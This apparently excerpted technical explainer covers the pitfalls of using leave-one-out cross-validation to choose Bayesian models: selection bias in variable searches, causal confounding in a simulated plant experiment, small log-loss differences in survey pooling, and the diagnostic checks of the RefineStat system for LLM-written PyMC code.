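LOO also assumes that the model will forecast one missing observation while knowing all the others. For time series, the script should leave out everything after the forecast date. If the model will be used on new schools or hospitals, the script should leave out whole schools or hospitals.

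### Searching through useless variables

In *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, Piironen and Vehtari (2015) tested how well cross-validation chooses variables. They simulated data with 100 possible predictors, only 15 of which affected the outcome. They generated 50 data sets for each combination of size (100, 200 or 400 observations) and level of correlation between predictors. A "forward search" started with no predictors and repeatedly added whichever one most improved the cross-validated log score. They then scored the chosen models on 1,000 new observations.

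With 100 observations, the search often chose models that forecast no better than a model with no predictors, and sometimes worse. The cross-validated scores of the models it visited were far too optimistic compared with their scores on new data. This gap shrank with more data but was still visible at 400 observations. The two scores agreed on average for the model with no predictors and the model with all 100 predictors, because neither involved any selection. This shows that the cross-validation was sound and that the search caused the bias.

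Real data gave similar results. The bias was considerable for a sonar data set with 60 predictors and 208 observations, and for two cancer data sets, one with 1,536 predictors and 54 observations and the other with 2,000 predictors and 62 observations.

A rough calculation shows how large the bias can be. Take a predictor with no real effect, and let z be its estimated effect divided by the standard error, which is roughly a standard normal variable. Adding the predictor changes the LOO score by about z²/2 − 1, where the 1 is the penalty for estimating another parameter. On the same number of new observations, it lowers the total log score by about z²/2, because the whole estimated effect is an error. A search picks the predictor with the largest z²:

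| Useless predictors to choose from | Average change in LOO score | Average change on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | +0.9 | −1.9 |
| 100 | +2.9 | −3.9 |
| 1,000 | +5.0 | −6.0 |

The LOO estimate is right on average when there is only one candidate predictor, but when the best of 100 is chosen, the estimate is a gain of 2.9 for a change that makes the forecasts worse by 3.9. The better a predictor scores by chance, the more it harms the forecasts, because a larger estimated effect is a larger error. A forward search repeats this choice at every step, and picking ten predictors out of 100 involves scoring 955 models.

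### Correcting for the lucky choice

McLatchie and Vehtari estimate how much the best of K models would gain by luck, using the order-statistics formula described for AutoStan. They use the better-scoring half of the candidates to estimate the spread of lucky gains. If the best gain is no larger than luck would typically produce, they treat the candidates as equally good.

In a forward search, they also subtract 1.5 times the expected lucky gain from the score of any step that fails this test. They subtract more than the lucky gain because a lucky variable also makes the real forecasts worse, as in the table. The factor of 1.5 is a compromise based on a single published example, and in some of their simulations 2 worked better.

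To test the method, they compared predictors on data sets of 100 observations in which at most one predictor had any effect. With 100 candidate models, choosing by LOO was unsafe until that predictor's true coefficient reached about 0.3. This agrees with the calculation above, because a coefficient of 0.3 gives a z of about 3.1, just above the highest z among 100 useless predictors, which is about 2.8.

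In forward searches on simulated data much like Piironen and Vehtari's, the corrected score showed roughly where extra variables stopped helping, but it understated the bias when there were as many variables as observations. On real data, it corrected too much in the sonar problem and too little for some small models in other problems. Its main advantage is speed. It takes seconds or minutes, while repeating the whole search inside an outer cross-validation can take days.

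McLatchie and Vehtari also tried a stricter rule, stopping the search when no variable improved the score by two or three standard errors. It often stopped too early and led to worse forecasts when many variables each had a small real effect. A two-standard-error rule would carry the same risk in AutoStan.

Piironen and Vehtari got the best average results from a reference forecast that combined the forecasts of many possible models, weighted by posterior probability, instead of selecting one model. If a user needs a smaller model, they recommend "projection", which fits the smaller model to the reference forecasts instead of to the noisy data. In the simulations with only 100 observations, projected models with 10 to 15 variables forecast almost as well as the full average.

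### A plant treatment that seems to do nothing

Even a score with no selection bias can't show whether a treatment works. Richard McElreath demonstrates this in a statistics textbook with a simulated experiment on 100 plants. Two chapters of an online companion to the book, *The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror* and *Ulysses' Compass*, repeat the analysis.

The plants start about 10 units tall, and half of them get an antifungal soil treatment. Fungus then grows on 50% of the untreated plants and 10% of the treated ones, and it reduces a plant's growth by 3 units on average. The treatment therefore adds an average of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 units of growth, all by preventing fungus. The researcher measures height and fungus at the end.

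The table compares three models of final height. The treatment effect is a fraction of the starting height, and the last column gives the standard error of the difference from the best score.

| Predictors besides starting height | Estimated treatment effect (95% interval) | LOO score | Below the best | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment and fungus | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) | −180.7 | | |
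| Treatment | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.15) | −201.3 | 20.6 | 4.9 |
| None | | −202.9 | 22.3 | 5.8 |

The model with fungus scores better by more than four standard errors, and it is the best forecaster. It estimates no treatment effect because treatment provides no further information about growth once the model accounts for fungus. Reading that estimate as the effect of treating the soil would lead someone to conclude that the treatment is useless. The model without fungus estimates the effect correctly, at 9%, or 0.9 units for a plant 10 units tall, and the interval includes the true 1.2.

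An automated search would probably remove the treatment altogether. Once fungus is in the model, the treatment can't improve the forecasts. Even without fungus, adding the treatment improves the LOO score by only 1.7, with a standard error of 2.4, so a loop that required an improvement of at least two standard errors would reject it.

The opposite error is also possible. In a second simulation, with 1,000 plants, the treatment reduces fungus but fungus doesn't affect growth. An unmeasured factor, such as moisture, increases both fungus and growth. The model with fungus estimates a positive treatment effect of 0.05 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.08), although the true effect is zero. Without fungus, the estimate is −0.01 (−0.04 to 0.02). McElreath writes that the model with fungus "misleads because it asks the wrong question", and notes that it would also forecast better here.

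More data or a fresh test set would not help, because new plants grown the same way would show the same pattern. The researcher has to use knowledge of how the variables affect one another. Here, a rule against using anything measured after the treatment would be enough, and a person could give it to the agent before the search.

### Voters who all look alike to the score

Gelman (2015), in *3 reasons why you can't always use predictive performance*, describes a different problem, in which the right model scores only slightly better than the others. He and Wei Wang used cross-validated log loss to compare models of 71 answers from a large US election survey. The models predicted each answer from the respondent's income and state. One ignored differences between states ("complete pooling"), another estimated each state separately ("no pooling"), and a third moved each state's estimates towards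 the national pattern, more strongly where there were few respondents ("partial pooling").

Partial pooling scored best, as expected, and no pooling scored badly because its estimates for small states were very noisy. But partial pooling beat complete pooling by a surprisingly small margin, even though complete pooling ignores the differences between states, which is clearly unrealistic.

Gelman explains this with an example in which 40% of a group would give a certain answer:

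| Forecast | Expected log loss per person | Excess over the true proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (true) | 0.6730 | 0 |
| 41% | 0.6732 | 0.0002 |
| 38% | 0.6739 | 0.0008 |
| 44% | 0.6763 | 0.0033 |

Nearly all of the loss is entropy, which no forecast can reduce, and the rest is tiny when a forecast is off by only a few percentage points. The improvement from 44% to 41% would need about 1,500 respondents in that group to reach two standard errors under the paired formula used for AutoStan, and the improvement from 38% to 41% would need about 37,000.

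Yet such differences matter in politics. Gelman points out that 38%, 41% and 44% were Mitt Romney's shares of the two-party vote in Massachusetts, New Jersey and Oregon in the 2012 presidential election. A model that gives these states the same estimate misses differences that a political scientist wants to study.

Gelman suggests comparing forecasts by state instead of by voter. This makes the errors easier to interpret, because a four-point miss is obviously worse than a one-point miss. But grouping the same survey answers by state adds no information about which model is right. With 1,000 respondents in a state, the observed proportion has a standard error of 1.5 points. A better test would compare the forecasts with election results, which count millions of votes.

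### A better score from a worse posterior

Some researchers also use held-out scores to choose between methods for computing a posterior. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande et al., 2022) shows that the method with the better score can produce the less accurate posterior, even for simple linear regression.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model estimates a mean from 100 measurements and assumes their noise has a standard deviation of 1, when it is really 2. The exact posterior for the mean has a standard deviation of 0.1. A crude approximation with the same centre has a standard deviation of 1.73, which is 17 times too wide.

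| Posterior for the mean | Standard deviation of forecasts | Expected NLPD |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.00 | 2.92 |
| Crude approximation | 2.00 | 2.12 |

The crude approximation scores much better because its excess uncertainty about the mean compensates, by chance, for the missing noise. Its forecasts are almost as good as those of the true distribution, which would score 2.11. But it gives the mean a 95% interval of about ±3.4, when ±0.4 would be right. The exact posterior's interval of ±0.2 is also wrong, but by much less. Someone who needs only forecasts can safely use the approximation, but to learn the mean, they should correct the noise level instead.

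Deshpande and colleagues also show that the log score can rank forecasts differently from root-mean-square error. For example, among the normal forecasts discussed at the start, the one with the right standard deviation of 1 but a mean 0.3 too high has an expected NLPD of 1.46 and a root-mean-square error of 1.04. The overconfident forecast with the right mean has a smaller error, 1.00, but a higher NLPD, 2.23.

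### Should a forecast score choose between theories?

In *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018) object that LOO can fail to strongly support a simple theory even when unlimited data agree with it. Their first example is a general law, such as "all ravens are black", which gives every new raven a 100% chance of being black. The rival model treats the proportion of black ravens as unknown and starts with every value equally plausible.

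After n black ravens and no others, the rival forecasts each left-out raven with a probability of n/(n + 1), so the law's lead in LOO score is

n × log( (n + 1)/n )

The law's lead in total LOO log score is 0.95 after 10 black ravens and 0.995 after 100, and it never exceeds 1. The rival's forecasts improve with more ravens, so the law's lead per raven shrinks about as fast as the number of ravens grows. Converting the LOO scores into weights that sum to 100% gives the law at most 73%. The Bayes factor, which compares the probabilities that the two models assigned in advance to all the data, favours the law by n + 1 to 1 after n black ravens and grows without limit. With another common prior for the rival, additional black ravens even reduce LOO's support for the law.

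Supporters of LOO reply that it measures forecasting ability, so the difference should be small here. After 100 black ravens, the rival gives the next one a 99% chance of being black, and the two forecasts are interchangeable for most purposes. The weights also don't measure the probability that a theory is true. McLatchie and Vehtari add that finding the true predictors isn't useful if including them makes forecasts worse, which can happen when an effect is too small to estimate well.

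Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019), in *Rejoinder*, do not accept that LOO, or methods that combine models by their LOO scores, suit the aims of mathematical psychology, where researchers want to know which theory the data support. Other scientists want the best approximating model. *Identifying the Best Approximating Model in Bayesian Phylogenetics*, a study of models of evolution, concludes that Bayes factors are inadequate for that purpose and recommends LOO.

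The disagreement matters for a search that keeps the model with the higher score. If an extra parameter has no real effect, the model that includes it still gets the higher LOO score whenever z² is above 2, which happens 16% of the time. More data doesn't lower that rate, but it does reduce the harm to each forecast, because the total loss of about z²/2 is spread over more observations. LOO is therefore a reasonable guide for a search that only has to forecast well, but a researcher shouldn't assume that every term in the final program has a real effect.

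### Comparing simulated data with real data

A LOO score ranks models against each other, but the top-ranked model can still describe the data poorly. A posterior predictive check tests a single model against the data. The researcher uses the fitted model to simulate many data sets of the same size as the real one, then checks whether they resemble it in some important respect, such as the largest value or the share of zeros.

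In the earlier example, an instrument's measurements are exactly 0 in 5% of cases. A normal model will practically never simulate an exact zero, so the check fails immediately. The failed check also shows what is wrong with the model, which a single score does not.

An overfitted model may pass a posterior predictive check because it can reproduce the real data very well. The plant model with fungus would pass too, because it describes the plants correctly. Someone also has to choose which features to compare, and an agent that chose them itself could choose the ones its model already matches.

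Researchers often combine several methods. *Hierarchical Bayesian Regression for experimental psychology* treats a difference in leave-one-out score as meaningful only if it exceeds both 4 and twice its standard error. It also uses Bayes factors to measure the evidence for an effect, and posterior predictive checks to see whether the model's distribution has the right shape.

### RefineStat: seven checks before the score

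Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic (2025), in *RefineStat*, built a similar combination into an automated search. Their system uses a small language model, with at most 8 billion parameters, to write Bayesian models in PyMC. RefineStat first rejects code that misuses the language, for example by giving a distribution a parameter it doesn't have. It then runs each program and applies seven checks:

- R-hat is close to 1.
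- The effective sample size is large enough in the middle of the posterior.
- It is also large enough in the tails.
- There are no divergences.
- The sampler moves freely between regions of high and low probability.
- Nearly all the k values from PSIS-LOO are acceptable.
- The LOO score is a finite number.

A program that passes at least five checks is eligible. If it passes fewer, the language model rewrites the part that describes the data or the priors. Finally, RefineStat returns the eligible program with the highest LOO score. AutoStan showed its agent similar diagnostics but let it decide how to respond.

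The results for a simulated data set of counts show why a search needs both the checks and the score. The table compares programs that two language models wrote with and without RefineStat:

| Language model | RefineStat | Checks passed | R-hat | Divergences | LOO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | no | 3 | 4.13 | 1,634 | −21.61 |
| Llama 3 | yes | 6 | 1.00 | 13 | −152.30 |
| CodeGemma | no | 7 | 1.00 | 0 | −154.42 |
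| CodeGemma | yes | 7 | 1.00 | 0 | −22.76 |

A search that used only the score would choose the first program, although its R-hat shows that the sampling failed completely. The seven checks exclude that program, but CodeGemma's two programs both pass them all, even though one scores about 132 higher. The checks only show whether the sampler worked, so a badly chosen model can still pass.

Kanda and colleagues call RefineStat's score with Llama 3 "marginally" lower than the unaided score, but the difference is about 131. RefineStat's scores on this data set had standard deviations of more than 120 between runs, so another run could give a very different result.

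The pass mark of five is lenient. On a well-known data set about coaching in eight schools, programs from one language model averaged 102 divergences and still passed. A program could also fail the check on k, which indicates an unreliable LOO score, and still win because that score is too high. Making this check compulsory would prevent that with little drawback.

None of the seven checks compares simulated data with the real data, although the Bayesian workflow that Kanda and colleagues follow includes that step. A person could add this check by choosing a few features of the data before the search, such as the share of zeros and the largest value, and having the script reject any program whose simulations never match them.
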